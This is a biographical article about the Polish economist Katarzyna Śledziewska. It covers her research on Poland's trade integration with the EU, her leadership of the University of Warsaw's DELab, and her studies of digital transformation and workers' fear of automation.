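# Katarzyna Śledziewska: economist at the University of Warsaw and head of DELab

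## Education and research on European trade integration

Katarzyna Śledziewska is a Polish economist at the University of Warsaw who studies the digital economy and the effects of artificial intelligence on firms and public institutions. Since 2016 she has been managing director of DELab UW, the university's Digital Economy Lab, and since 2021 she has also headed the Department of Digital Economics at the Faculty of Economic Sciences. For roughly the first twenty years of her career, she studied how agreements between neighbouring countries affect their trade and how Poland's trade changed as the country moved towards membership of the European Union.

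### Degrees and posts to 2020

Śledziewska's first qualification was a 1992 diploma in economics from the Université de Picardie in Amiens, France. The CV that DELab UW publishes also lists a master's degree from the University of Warsaw (1994), where she specialised in the economics and organisation of foreign trade, and a postgraduate MBA from the Międzynarodowa Szkoła Zarządzania, an international school of management (1996). She completed her doctorate at the University of Warsaw in 1999 under J. J. Michałek and her habilitation there in 2013.

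The habilitation is a degree above the doctorate, with no counterpart in Britain or the United States. A Polish scholar earns it with a substantial body of research done after the doctorate, often a second dissertation, and is then called a *doktor habilitowany*, or "dr hab." Candidates for promotion also write an *autoreferat*, an account of their own record for the reviewers and the committee. Weresa (2025) describes it in *Autoreferat w postępowaniach awansowych* as partly an ordered self-assessment. In Poland, "professor" can be either a title or a post. The President of the Republic confers the title, which a scholar keeps for life. The post is at one university, and someone with a habilitation can hold it without the title. Śledziewska has the post, so her name is written with "dr hab." before it and "prof. UW" after it. The University of Warsaw lists her as an associate professor on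 her English-language staff page.

From 2000 to 2019 she was an *adiunkt*, roughly an assistant professor, in the faculty's Department of Macroeconomics and Foreign Trade. She spent 2004–2005 as a researcher at the University of Nottingham's School of Economics, her only long break from Warsaw in those years. She became a university professor in 2020.

### From the Europe Agreement to intra-industry trade

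Her master's thesis assessed the trade effects of the Europe Agreement, the treaty signed on 16 December 1991 that associated Poland with what was then the European Communities. Its trade provisions took effect on 1 March 1992 and the full agreement on 1 February 1994, according to Kawecka-Wyrzykowska's *Effects of the Europe Agreement on Polish Economy and Pre-Accession Challenges* (1997). So Śledziewska was writing about a treaty whose effects had hardly begun. Poland had freed trade in about 40% of industrial products in 1993, but most of the remaining cuts came between 1995 and 1999.

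Michałek, her doctoral supervisor, was studying the next stage of the same process, Poland's accession to the EU. In *Poland's Accession to the European Union*, Fidrmuc, Huber and Michalek (1999) estimated that Polish tariffs on non-EU countries would fall by more than ten percentage points for about 14% of manufacturing commodity groups once Poland joined. Śledziewska's doctorate, from the same year, covered the theory of economic integration and intra-industry trade, using Poland's goods trade with the EU as its case study.

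Intra-industry trade is two countries selling each other goods of the same industry, cars for cars and not coal for cars. Economists usually measure it with the Grubel–Lloyd index. If X is a country's exports in one industry and M its imports, then

GL = 1 − |X − M| / (X + M)

If Poland sells the EU 80 million euros' worth of cars and buys 120 million euros' worth, the gap is 40 million, the total is 200 million, and the index is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. The index ranges from 0, when goods move in one direction only, to 1, when two-way trade is perfectly balanced. The result depends a lot on how broadly an industry is defined. A category that includes both engines and finished buses will show two-way trade even when one country specialises in engines and the other in buses.

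The distinction matters for a country about to open its market. If trade grows between industries, some industries shrink and their workers have to find a different kind of job, whereas if it grows within industries, many can move to another firm in the same line of business. Adjustment therefore depends on new trade rather than existing trade. This is the idea behind marginal intra-industry trade, the subject of a 2003 article by Śledziewska and A. Cieślik on Poland's adjustment before accession. The usual marginal measure applies the same formula to changes in exports and imports. If exports in the example rise by 10, to 90, and imports by 50, to 170, the ordinary index is still fairly high at 0.69, but the marginal one is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33, because most of the new trade is imports.

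### Forecasts with the gravity model

How much more would Poland trade with Western Europe once the barriers fell? In the early 1990s economists mostly approached this with the gravity model, in which trade rises with the size of two economies and falls with the distance between them. A simple version is

ln T = a + b₁ ln Y₁ + b₂ ln Y₂ − b₃ ln D + cA

where T is the trade between two countries, Y₁ and Y₂ are their national incomes, D is the distance between them, and A equals 1 if they share a trade agreement and 0 if they do not. The researcher estimates the coefficients from data on many pairs of countries. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, the agreement works as a multiplier. With c = 0.3, trade is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times what it would otherwise be, so the agreement goes with about 35% more trade.

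Forecasts for Central Europe differed. Richard Baldwin calculated in 1994 that some western countries' exports to the region should have been 4 to 11 times their actual level in 1989. Daniel Gros and Andrzej Gonciarz replied that Baldwin had overvalued the region's national incomes; with lower figures, they found no unused potential for EU exports by 1992. Śledziewska reviewed this dispute at Nottingham with Chris Milner, the university's professor of international economics, and both were sceptical of the method. They argued that a gap between predicted and actual trade may reflect a badly specified equation rather than untapped potential. The coefficient c is similarly unreliable because it can also reflect any other policy or circumstance that sets the signatories apart. Gravity studies nearly always use total trade or broad aggregates, which hide what happens to individual products.

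### What the agreement did to Poland's imports

Milner and Śledziewska issued *Capturing Regional Integration Effects in the Presence of Other Trade Shocks* as a Nottingham working paper in December 2005. The *Open Economies Review* published it in 2008 as *Capturing Regional Trade Effects in the Presence of Other Trade Effects*. A fellowship from the Foundation for Polish Science supported Śledziewska's research.

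Their question goes back to a classic problem in the theory of integration. A preferential tariff cut can create trade, when cheaper imports replace more expensive domestic production or let people buy more. It can also divert trade, when buyers switch from an efficient outside supplier to a less efficient partner whose goods are now exempt from the tariff. Suppose a machine costs 100 dollars from the EU and 95 from elsewhere, and Poland charges a 10% tariff on both. The Polish buyer would pay 110 dollars for the EU machine or 104.50 for the other, and so buys the non-EU one. If Poland abolishes the tariff for the EU alone, the buyer switches and saves 4.50, but the treasury loses 9.50 in revenue, so the country loses 5 dollars on that machine. It also gains from any extra machines that people buy at the lower price, and data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

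Poland in the 1990s was a hard place to measure it. The country was also lowering tariffs for its Central European neighbours, for the members of the European Free Trade Association, and for the Baltic states, Turkey, Israel and the Faroe Islands. China's share of Polish imports meanwhile rose from about 0.1% at the start of the decade to about 4% in 2003. A comparison of trade before and after the Europe Agreement would have mixed all of this together. But Poland had cut its tariffs at different times for different goods, and Milner and Śledziewska could use that variation. They collected manufactured imports and tariffs for 1995–2002 at the level of six-digit customs codes, which gave them more than 20,000 observations, and estimated two equations:

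Δ ln(imports from the EU) = β₀ + β₁ Δ ln(1 + EU tariff) + year effects

Δ ln(imports from elsewhere) = μ₀ + μ₁ Δ ln(1 + EU tariff) + μ₂ Δ ln(1 + ordinary tariff) + year effects

The "ordinary" tariff is the most-favoured-nation rate, which Poland charged World Trade Organization members that had no special deal. A positive μ₁ indicates diversion, meaning that a lower tariff on EU goods goes with fewer imports from non-EU countries.

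Milner and Śledziewska found that a one-point cut in the EU tariff raised imports of a product from the EU by 0.95% on average and lowered imports from the rest of the world by 1.28%. They applied these responses to each year's actual tariff cuts and import values, and counted any import growth that trade diversion did not account for as trade creation.

| Year | Extra imports from the EU (million US dollars) | Share diverted from other suppliers |
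|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 458 | 73% |
| 1997 | 528 | 72% |
| 1998 | 438 | 74% |
| 1999 | 456 | 68% |
| 2000 | 21 | 67% |
| 2001 | 5.9 | 90% |
| 2002 | 6.1 | 84% |

Over the first four years, trade diversion came to 1,347 million dollars out of 1,880 million, or about 72%. After 1999, with most of the tariff cuts complete, both trade creation and diversion almost vanished. Poland's other free-trade partners were partly shielded. When Milner and Śledziewska excluded them from the "rest of the world", the loss for each point of EU tariff reduction grew from 1.28% to 1.80%. When they excluded China instead, it was 1.38%. They concluded that the agreement had probably lowered Poland's welfare during the years of its introduction, "in static terms, at least". Krzysztof Marczewski, using data for 1996, had earlier found that trade creation outweighed diversion.

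The direction of the tariff effects is fairly secure because it holds in every version of the working paper's equations, but the balance between creation and diversion is much less certain. Milner and Śledziewska also ran versions that control for how much of each product Poland already bought from the EU. When they measured this by the EU's share of Polish imports, the response of EU imports rose to 1.30% and the loss to other suppliers fell to 1.00%. They warned that the size of the effects depends on the specification, but gave dollar amounts only for the basic equations. Scaling the table by the alternative coefficients reverses the result, giving about 1,050 million dollars of diversion and 1,510 million of creation for 1996–1999. When the control is the amount of EU imports instead of their share, diversion again dominates, at about 82%.

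They also dropped every case of zero trade. The growth figures therefore omit goods that Poland began to buy from the EU only after the tariff fell, and some of that new trade may have been trade creation. The evidence that trade diversion occurred and was short-lived is stronger than the evidence that it outweighed creation, which is the basis for the verdict on welfare. A static calculation also excludes investment, productivity and the value of eventual membership, which were large parts of the case for the agreement.

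### Trade regionalism and the later gravity studies

By the time the article appeared, Poland had been in the EU for four years and no longer had its own trade policy, and Śledziewska's interest widened to regional trade agreements in general. Her habilitation is based on *Regionalizm handlowy w XXI wieku* (Trade Regionalism in the 21st Century), a 2012 book that combines the theory of these agreements with an empirical analysis of them. Economists had long disagreed about their effects. Jagdish Bhagwati and others held that they discriminate against outsiders, burden firms with overlapping rules and draw governments away from worldwide liberalisation. Baldwin's "domino theory" is more favourable. When a bloc forms or deepens, exporters outside it lose sales to rivals within it and press their governments to join. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, so discrimination itself can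 spread free trade. Śledziewska and Bartosz Witkowski had addressed this domino effect in a 2011 article on the EU's common commercial policy.

In much of her later empirical work she returned to the gravity model, using more elaborate forms than the ones she and Milner had criticised. With Tomasz Brodzicki, Dorota Ciołek and Stanisław Umiński she estimated an extended gravity model of Polish trade on panel data, which follow the same trading partners over several years. Such data partly answer the earlier objection, because they let researchers separate a partner country's lasting characteristics from the effects of changes over time. In another paper she and Brodzicki added the technology gap between Poland and its partners to the equation. She has continued to write about distance, including a "digital distance" between countries in *International Trade 4.0* (Śledziewska, 2025).

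Tinatin Akhvlediani was her main co-author on the Visegrad countries (Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia). In a 2017 article, they studied how the EU's common commercial policy affected these countries' exports. In another, they returned to the "hub-and-spoke" hypothesis, an old worry about the Europe Agreements. If the EU signs a separate treaty with each Central European country, a factory in Germany can sell freely to all of them, while a factory in Poland still faces barriers in Hungary, so investors have a reason to build in the EU, the hub. In 2018, Iryna Gauger and Śledziewska examined the same four countries by sector to see whether broader agreements increase their trade.

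Śledziewska wrote around twenty books, chapters and articles with Elżbieta Czarny, her most frequent co-author, between 2007 and 2017. Their subjects ranged from the euro area and the financial crisis to the world pork market. Their *Polska w handlu światowym* (Poland in World Trade, 2009) examines Poland's place first in the global trading system and then in its regional agreements, according to a review by Chilimoniuk-Przeździecka and Kuźnar (2011). In a 2017 chapter, Czarny and Śledziewska asked to what extent Poland's exports are Polish, since customs statistics record the full price of an exported car even if much of that price paid for imported parts. Śledziewska also wrote a textbook on the theory of European integration with Anna Czarczyńska, *Teoria europejskiej integracji gospodarczej*, which reached a revised second edition.

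Other economists have cited little of this research in the journals and working papers tracked by EconPapers, the field's main open index. In October 2025, its page *Details about Katarzyna Śledziewska* showed three citations each for the article with Milner and the one on Visegrad exports, and 58 for a 2019 article by Damian Zięba, Ryszard Kokoszczyński and Śledziewska on how price shocks spread between cryptocurrencies. The index misses many books and much work in Polish, where a large part of her trade research appeared, so the difference in citations reflects her international readership more than her standing in Poland.

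Her last large trade project dealt with a flaw in the gravity equation that panel data do not fix. The equation's variable for trade agreements, A, is 1 for any agreement, whether it only reduces tariffs or also covers investment, services and public procurement. With a grant from Poland's National Science Centre, Słok-Wódkowska and Śledziewska (2015) classified the EU's agreements and examined the trade measures in each to find out which provisions influence integration. They published the paper, *Anatomy of the EU Regional Trade Agreements*, in DELab's working-paper series.

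## The move to digital-economy research and the leadership of DELab

DELab UW opened to the public in 2014 and issued *Anatomy of the EU Regional Trade Agreements* the following year. It brought together economists, sociologists, lawyers and computer scientists to study digital technology. Śledziewska joined its management while she was still publishing mainly on trade. The digital subjects in her CV start in 2015, so she seems to have come to the field through her management role there.

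### How DELab began

Anna Giza-Poleszczuk, one of the university's vice-rectors, initiated the centre, according to the University of Warsaw, and Google supported it with a grant. *Uniwersytet Warszawski* (2015), a University of Warsaw staff magazine, described it as a research institute shared by the university and Google. DELab UW dates its foundation to 1 December 2013, but it opened publicly on 2 April 2014, which is probably why some profiles, such as b2match's *University of Warsaw*, give 2014 as the founding year.

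Giza-Poleszczuk ran the centre before Śledziewska. In late 2014, according to DELab UW, Giza-Poleszczuk was both managing director and vice-rector, while Śledziewska was coordinator. The centre had just opened an "action zone" on the third floor of the university library, where students could develop start-ups with mentors and meet entrepreneurs. Giza-Poleszczuk said the centre's first research results were a book and a policy paper on entrepreneurship at universities.

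Śledziewska chaired the organising committee of DELab's first international conference, "Digital Ecosystems", held on 29 June 2015. Twelve days earlier she had spoken about Poland's place in the world pork trade at a meeting that the butchers' association helped to organise. She became DELab's managing director in 2016.

### Digital skills and e-government

In her first studies of digital technology, she examined how well Polish firms and workers could use it. With R. Gabryelczyk, she compared the digital skills of small and medium-sized firms in Poland and the rest of the EU. In September 2015, she and Renata Włoch, now DELab's scientific director, presented "(Un)digital Poland", on the skills of the workforce, at a conference in Kotor. The same year, they wrote a report with D. Ziębiński on the digital transformation of small Polish firms. According to *DELab UW*, a profile by Poland's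 academic exchange agency, NAWA, Google commissioned DELab to write reports on small firms' digital skills in more than a dozen European countries.

Śledziewska then turned to e-government. With A. Levai and Damian Zięba, she presented two papers in October 2015 that compared Poland with other EU countries, one on the use of online public services and the other on internet infrastructure. Both appeared in a journal in 2016. That year the Ministry of Foreign Affairs commissioned her to lead a study titled "E-government in Poland Compared with the European Union: How We (Don't) Use It".

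The ministry also commissioned a study of geo-blocking and price differences in online trade between EU countries, which combined her two fields. Geo-blocking means refusing or redirecting online customers because of where they are. A German shop's website might reject a Polish address or send the customer to a Polish version of the site with higher prices. The EU had abolished tariffs between its members long before, but geo-blocking could still stop goods from crossing borders.

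### The 2018 geo-blocking paper

In 2018 the EU adopted Regulation 2018/302 against unjustified geo-blocking. In *Regulation of Geo-blocking* (2018), Mazur, Śledziewska and Zieba asked whether the regulation dealt with the real reason online trade between member states was low. About 15% of European consumers bought online from abroad, but only 8% of European companies sold online to other countries. In Poland, 9.5% of small and medium-sized firms sold online in 2017, and 4% sold online to other EU countries.

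The first half of the paper analyses the law and concludes that the rules are narrow. A trader may not block a foreign customer from its website, redirect the customer without consent, or refuse a foreign card of a type it accepts at home. But it does not have to deliver to every country, and it may charge different prices in different markets if the difference is not discriminatory. The ban on refusing to sell does not apply to online services that mainly provide copyrighted works, and the regulation does not cover audiovisual services at all.

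For the economic half, Mazur and colleagues used a 2017 survey of 6,901 owners of Polish firms with fewer than 50 employees. The polling company PBS ran it each year with Bank Pekao, and DELab had added questions about digital technology. Their model is a simplified version of one by Elhanan Helpman, Marc Melitz and Yona Rubinstein, in which selling abroad carries a fixed cost that only the more productive firms can cover. If digital tools raise productivity, firms that have them should sell abroad online more often. The equation is a probit, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

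P(firm sells online abroad) = Φ(β₀ + β₁ digital + β₂ exporter + β₃ innovator + β₄ border + β₅ output + β₆ internet)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. "Digital" equals 1 if the firm used at least one of four technologies: analysis of customer data, software for internal management, software for working with business partners, or cloud computing. The next three variables record whether the firm exported, had recently introduced an innovation, and was in a border region. The last two measure the local output of the firm's sector and local internet access.

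Digital firms, exporters and innovators were more likely to sell online abroad. When Mazur and colleagues entered the four technologies separately, each had a statistically significant effect, with internal management software the weakest. Local internet access mattered for firms up to three years old, while customer data analysis had a strong effect among those over twelve. In tests, the basic model gave a firm that sold online abroad a higher probability than one that did not about 87% of the time.

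They concluded that the main barrier was small firms' low use of digital technology, and that further legal requirements would only make such firms less interested in selling abroad. The survey supports the first claim better than the second. It took place before the regulation existed, and the model has no variable for geo-blocking, so the analysis cannot compare the two barriers or test how firms respond to new rules. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a firm may buy software after it starts selling abroad. Since a firm that sells goods online to another country is already an exporter, the "exporter" variable partly repeats the outcome it is supposed to explain.

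### A Centre of Excellence with six labs

DELab has grown with money from IDUB, the "Initiative for Excellence – Research University" programme. Since December 2020 it has run an IDUB project, "Impactful Digital Alliance", which Śledziewska heads. In 2024 DELab became one of the university's Centres of Excellence. Śledziewska and Włoch direct it together and oversee six research labs.

| Research lab | Head | Faculty |
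|---|---|---|
| Digital transformation challenges: enterprises, work, skills | Joanna Siwińska-Gorzelak | Economic Sciences |
| Regulatory change in digital markets | Magdalena Słok-Wódkowska | Law and Administration |
| Deep mediatisation (how digital media reshape social life) | Marta Kołodziejska | Sociology |
| Digital transformation of cities | Kristóf Gyódi | Economic Sciences |
| Digitisation in the cultural and creative sectors | Wojciech Hardy | Economic Sciences |
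| Public policy in health care | Anna Nicińska | Economic Sciences |

Half of the heads had worked closely with Śledziewska before. Słok-Wódkowska was her co-author on trade and investment agreements, and Hardy and Gyódi were her doctoral students. Hardy defended a dissertation on digital disruption in the American comic-book market in 2019, and Gyódi defended one on digital technologies and new ways of creating value in 2022. Śledziewska's CV lists four more doctoral students, among them Michał Paliński, who works on the economics of privacy, and Satia Rożynek, who has her own National Science Centre grant to study how exposure to automation affects investment in skills.

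Separately from DELab, Śledziewska heads the Department of Digital Economics. At the Faculty of Economic Sciences, she developed a study path in the digital economy, with courses on AI, data, programming and visualisation. She also teaches a class on the economics of AI.

DELab has since moved again within the university and is now part of its Institute of Advanced Studies, which lists Śledziewska as the centre's coordinator. In *Zarządzenie nr 164 Rektora Uniwersytetu Warszawskiego* (2025), the rector created the institute, effective 1 January 2026, to continue research begun under IDUB.

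### Projects with small firms

Much of the work she manages is practical help for companies. She leads the university's part in the WAMA European Digital Innovation Hub, which runs from 2024 to 2026. Such hubs are regional centres, part-funded by the EU, that advise firms on new technology. WAMA offers small and medium-sized firms consulting, training and access to technology and experts, according to DELab UW's project list, *Nasze projekty*. The European Commission and the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development finance it.

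Śledziewska also coaches managers. Between 2023 and 2025 she earned certificates in coaching and in neuro-linguistic programming, a communication technique. In September 2025 she took a course for lead auditors of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems.

INAIR ("Increasing the Uptake of AI in Retail") combines training with research and is funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. *AI skills needs and gaps for MSMEs in the retail sector* (Włoch, Ślosarski and colleagues, 2024) examines what small retailers in Cyprus, Germany, Italy, Poland and Romania would need to know before they could use AI. Śledziewska worked on the research design, the statistics and the recommendations.

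The team began with a text-mining analysis of 1,699 publications on AI in retail and found that most came from technical disciplines and that research on skills in small firms was scarce. They added Eurostat data and 13 case studies of companies that used AI. They also held nine workshops and 13 in-depth interviews and collected more than 44,000 job adverts, according to DELab UW's summary of the research, *Sztuczna inteligencja w sektorze handlu detalicznego*.

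Only 0.5% of the adverts asked for AI skills. Employers wanted people who could use Excel, customer databases and the software that tracks stock and orders. Depending on the EU country, between 59% and 86% of retailers did not use AI, and many lacked the digital tools they would need first. About 12% of Polish retailers sold through e-commerce, against 25% in Germany, and the share using cloud services ranged from 13.8% in Romania to 58.4% in Italy. The advice to retailers was to put their data and basic systems in order, then try AI on one small task and expand only after it had shown a benefit. The diagnosis in the geo-blocking paper was similar, with small firms' weak digital foundations as the first problem.

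The job adverts are weaker evidence of low AI use than they look. Włoch and colleagues treated employers' lack of interest in AI skills as a sign of slow adoption, but some of the companies in their case studies bought ready-made tools from outside suppliers, and a shop that rents a chatbot does not need to advertise for an AI specialist. The figures for Germany also conflict. One passage puts AI use in German retail at 10%, the lowest of the sectors or countries compared, while another lists Germany among the countries with higher rates. The data are also from 2024 or earlier, so they describe retailers early in the spread of generative AI.

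INAIR has since turned the results into courses for owners, managers and employees. According to DELab UW's *AI4Retail*, the most advanced level covers the use of AI in company strategy, including stock management and customer service.

### Who has paid for the research

Google's grant helped DELab hire a team and join international research networks. Commissions from public bodies and companies followed. Śledziewska's CV, published by DELab UW, names the clients for studies she led, and the table gives a selection.

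| Client | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 2016 | E-government; geo-blocking |
| Google | 2017 | Digital skills in small and medium-sized Ukrainian firms |
| mytaxi | 2018 | The effect of its app on the taxi market |
| Ministry of Entrepreneurship and Technology | 2018 | A tool for assessing manufacturers' digital maturity |
| European Trade Union Institute | 2018 | Digitalisation and foreign-owned industry in Poland |
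| City of Warsaw | 2019 | The Airbnb market in the city |
| Polish Development Fund and Google | 2019 | Skills for the future |
| KGHM Polska Miedź, a copper company | 2022 | Digitalisation of work in mining |
| Chancellery of the Prime Minister | 2024 | Barriers to trade in services in the EU |

Śledziewska also led the university's part in three projects funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, one on the sharing economy and two on the future of the internet. In 2024, Gyódi managed a study of short-term rentals for the City of Warsaw, which had been a client before.

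In *About us*, DELab UW's staff address the question of Google's influence, writing that the grant agreement guaranteed their scientific autonomy from the beginning, especially in their choice of subjects and the opinions they expressed.

Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group in Washington, named DELab in its report *Google's Academic Influence in Europe* as one of several Google-funded bodies "designed to influence public policies" in European countries. In a press release of 16 March 2018, *New Report Reveals Google's Extensive Financial Support for European Academics*, the group accused Google of paying tens of millions of euros to build a network of friendly academics.

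A guarantee of autonomy can stop a sponsor from dictating subjects or conclusions, but researchers who depend on one company may still avoid work that would displease it. The watchdog's accusation is about why Google paid, and a sponsor's motive does not show that a particular finding is wrong. By 2018 DELab also had other sponsors, and the Foreign Ministry had commissioned the lab's 2016 study of geo-blocking.

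## Books and studies on digital transformation, automation and trade

Śledziewska wrote both of her general books on the digital economy, and most of her studies of automation, with the sociologist Renata Włoch. Włoch studied international relations and sociology at the University of Warsaw. She is now an associate professor in its Faculty of Sociology, where she helped to create a degree in digital sociology, according to *Who's afraid of automation?* (2024), the announcement of a talk the two gave at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies (wiiw). She studies the social effects of digital technology, especially in the labour market and education.

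In an early joint work, a 2017 chapter, Śledziewska and Włoch considered whether society should treat big data as a public good. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from anyone. Data meet the first condition, since copying a file does not use it up, but a company can keep its data to itself. Whether it should be free to do so is partly a question about power and institutions, which is closer to Włoch's field than to trade economics.

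### Two books on the digital economy

In *Gospodarka cyfrowa* (The Digital Economy, 2020), Śledziewska and Włoch describe how digital technology changes markets, production, consumption, work and what they call the "new generation state". They start from the idea that data are becoming a key resource in a world that used to depend on material ones, and they expect this to change the rules of the economy permanently.

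Śledziewska and Włoch (2021) presented the argument to international readers a year later in *The Economics of Digital Transformation*. The Routledge book seems to be a reworking of the Polish one, centred on the same four economic areas. DELab UW's *New book by Prof. Katarzyna Śledziewska and Prof. Renata Włoch* advertised it as updated with the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. Śledziewska and Włoch added chapters on globalisation and the pandemic after those on the market, production, work and consumption. The English book has no separate chapter on the state, but the two published an article on the digital transformation of the public sector in the same year.

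Datafication, the central term in both books, means turning an activity into data that someone can analyse and use. For example, if sensors record the vibration of a factory machine's bearing every second, an algorithm can look for the pattern that comes before a breakdown, and the factory can order the part in advance. Digital transformation is the wider change in how firms, institutions and markets work once they adopt such technology. Replacing paper forms with electronic ones is only a very early step in that change.

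Śledziewska and Włoch connect datafication with "data effects" and platformisation with "network effects". Platformisation is the move of trade and work onto online intermediaries. A data effect occurs when more users produce more data, the data improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. A network effect can occur without data analysis, because each new seller makes a marketplace more useful to buyers and each new buyer makes it more useful to sellers. Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections, for example from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among twenty.

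Both effects favour large firms, though probably not equally. The error in a statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs four times as much data to halve the error. Extra data therefore bring smaller and smaller improvements. Network effects are a stronger reason to expect one platform to dominate a market, but they weaken when people can easily use several platforms at once.

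Platforms make it cheaper to find a trading partner, but they gain power over both sides of the market because they control access to it. Firms link machines, data and software within their factories and with their suppliers, an arrangement known as Industry 4.0. Consumers get personalised offers and "phygital" services, which combine a physical shop with a digital one. Workers face automation and the spread of platform work.

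The books classify work by task rather than by whole job, using a scheme that Śledziewska and Włoch adapted from Paul Daugherty and James Wilson. The scheme also appears in the slides of their Vienna talk. In *Who's afraid of automation?* (2024), Śledziewska and Włoch assign machines routine tasks, data processing and decisions that follow set procedures. People keep management, entrepreneurship and non-routine physical and cognitive work. People and machines share other tasks, in which people contribute critical thinking and machines extend their mental or physical strength. Non-routine cognitive work now looks out of place among the tasks left to people. In a chapter dated December 2023 in the University of Warsaw's *Report from the Central European Social Survey in 2021-2022* (2024), Satia Rożynek, Śledziewska and Włoch wrote that AI had put the tasks of highly skilled workers at risk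 too.

The books organise existing research rather than test it. Śledziewska and Włoch present the English book as a "concise theoretical and conceptual framework" with examples from research and business. A comment on the cover of their *Gospodarka cyfrowa* praises its combination of economics and sociology, but publishers print such comments to recommend a book.

Śledziewska and Włoch have since applied the framework to particular groups of firms and workers. Their article on company strategy (2024) describes datafication technologies as a way to extract value from data about a firm's internal processes and surroundings. Firms adopt them hoping to become more competitive, more flexible and better at making decisions. Also in 2024, they published studies of small Polish firms' progress towards Industry 4.0 and, with Rożynek, of how employees in the Polish financial sector react to automation.

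### The survey of workers in six countries

Two journal articles from 2025 examine automation from workers' perspective. "Who's afraid of automation?", by Włoch, Śledziewska and Rożynek, appeared in *Technology in Society*. "Adapting to digital transformation", by Śledziewska, Włoch and M. Wilamowski, appeared in *Oeconomia Copernicana* and deals with the motivation to train. Both analyses use data from the first wave of the Central European Social Survey, and Śledziewska and Włoch (2025) presented them together in *Does fear of automation motivate workers to reskill?*

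The University of Warsaw runs this survey with IDUB money, and its research teams compete to have their questions included. Respondents in Austria, Czechia, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia filled in the questionnaire online between December 2021 and January 2022, with quotas for gender, age and the size of the place where they lived. Even with these quotas, an online sample can miss workers who rarely use the internet, and their feelings about technology may well be different.

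The Vienna slides give the sample as 11,000 people in the workforce, but that figure is almost certainly for the whole survey, which had 11,383 respondents. The University of Warsaw report gives the number of workers as 6,634, which fits the "approximately 7,000" that Śledziewska and Włoch mention elsewhere in the slides.

A third of the workers expected new technology to cause mass unemployment within ten years. Only one in five thought it would automate their own tasks, and 17% feared losing their job. Younger workers were the most worried about all three. In an earlier survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30% feared losing their job to technology, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (2022).

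In figures that Śledziewska and Włoch presented, 60% of workers said new technology had no impact on their current job, 29% said it complemented their work and 11% said it replaced some of it. Among workers with higher education, 43% said technology complemented their work, compared with 24% of those with only primary education.

### What goes with fear of automation

Śledziewska and Włoch define "fear of automation" as a person's awareness of being at risk of losing work to machines. The term merges what psychologists call fear, a response to a clear and present threat, with anxiety, which concerns a distant and vague one. They also treat this fear as a social fact. Following the sociologists Zygmunt Bauman and Frank Furedi, they argue that rapid change makes people feel generally vulnerable and that "fear entrepreneurs" gain from predictions about the end of work. One example they discuss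 is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that nearly half of all jobs were at risk. Other researchers heavily criticised the method behind it.

To measure this fear, they combined answers to three questions, each on a five-point scale, about job loss, the automation of one's tasks and mass unemployment. They then used ordinary least squares, which finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data. In outline, the model is

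fear = β₀ + β₁ complemented + β₂ replaced + β₃ routine + β₄ robots + β₅ lack of control + effects of age, gender, education and income + error

"Complemented" and "replaced" record what technology has done to the worker's tasks, and the comparison group is workers who report no impact. "Routine" is an index from the work of Maarten Goos and colleagues, whose usual form is

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

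A job that scores 8 for routine tasks and 2 for each of the other kinds has an index of ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2, or 0.69. One that scores 8 for abstract tasks and 2 for each of the others has an index of −2.08.

| Factor | How they measured it | Relation to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Technology has changed the worker's tasks | Worker's own answer | Higher fear |
| Routine work | Index of routine, manual and abstract tasks | Higher fear |
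| Technology in the sector | Industrial robots per thousand workers, by sector and country | Higher fear |
| Feeling of little control over one's life | Seven-point scale | Higher fear |
| Age | Survey answer | Higher fear among younger workers |
| Education and income | Survey answers | Higher fear among those with less |
| Gender | Survey answer | No significant relation |

Śledziewska and Włoch found more fear among people who had experienced either kind of change. This first result is the least expected, because economists usually regard technology that complements a worker as good for the worker. People who use a capable tool every day may see more clearly what it could do alone. The result is consistent with the lower fear among educated workers, because the regression compares people with similar education.

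The robot figures support a narrower conclusion than the one in the slides, which refer to exposure to "digital technologies". Industrial robots are used mainly in manufacturing. A bank has almost none, even if software does much of its clerical work, so this variable mostly separates manufacturing from other sectors.

Workers in the same occupation or sector resemble one another, so Śledziewska and Włoch rightly adjusted the model's margins of error for ten broad occupations and 21 sectors. With as few as ten groups, however, this correction tends to leave the margins too narrow, so small effects are less certain than they look.

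Respondents also all answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey covered information systems, specialised software, algorithms and robots. It can show which workers felt exposed to those technologies, but a lawyer or programmer who saw little threat in January 2022 might answer differently now.

### Fear and the wish to retrain

Two-thirds of the workers said they were willing to take further training. When asked what kind, 39% chose training for their occupation, 24% software skills, 16% programming and 12% a university degree. Śledziewska and Włoch tested eight hypotheses about which workers would be more willing.

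| Workers expected to be more willing | Finding |
|---|---|
| In sectors exposed to automation | More willing |
| In mid-career | Young workers were more willing, especially to learn programming |
| Women | Men took part more |
| Whose tasks technology had replaced | More willing, especially to learn digital skills |
| Afraid of losing their job | More willing, especially to learn software and programming |
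| Expecting mass technological unemployment | Less willing |
| With higher education | Partly: those with vocational education were less willing |
| With earlier training | More willing |

Workers who feared for their own jobs tended to be more interested in training, while those who feared mass unemployment tended to be less interested. This may be because someone who thinks only their present job is in danger sees training as a way to find another, while someone who expects most jobs to disappear may see no point in it. If so, a drawback of the single index in the first study is that it adds together two fears with opposite relations to training, so two workers with the same score could respond to automation quite differently.

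The slides are inconsistent about what Śledziewska and Włoch expected. In the opening list, people who fear mass unemployment are expected to be more willing to train, but the table of results gives the opposite hypothesis and marks it as supported. The slides also label the mid-career hypothesis "partially supported", although the finding is about young workers. The results may be sound, but these problems make them weaker as confirmation of a theory.

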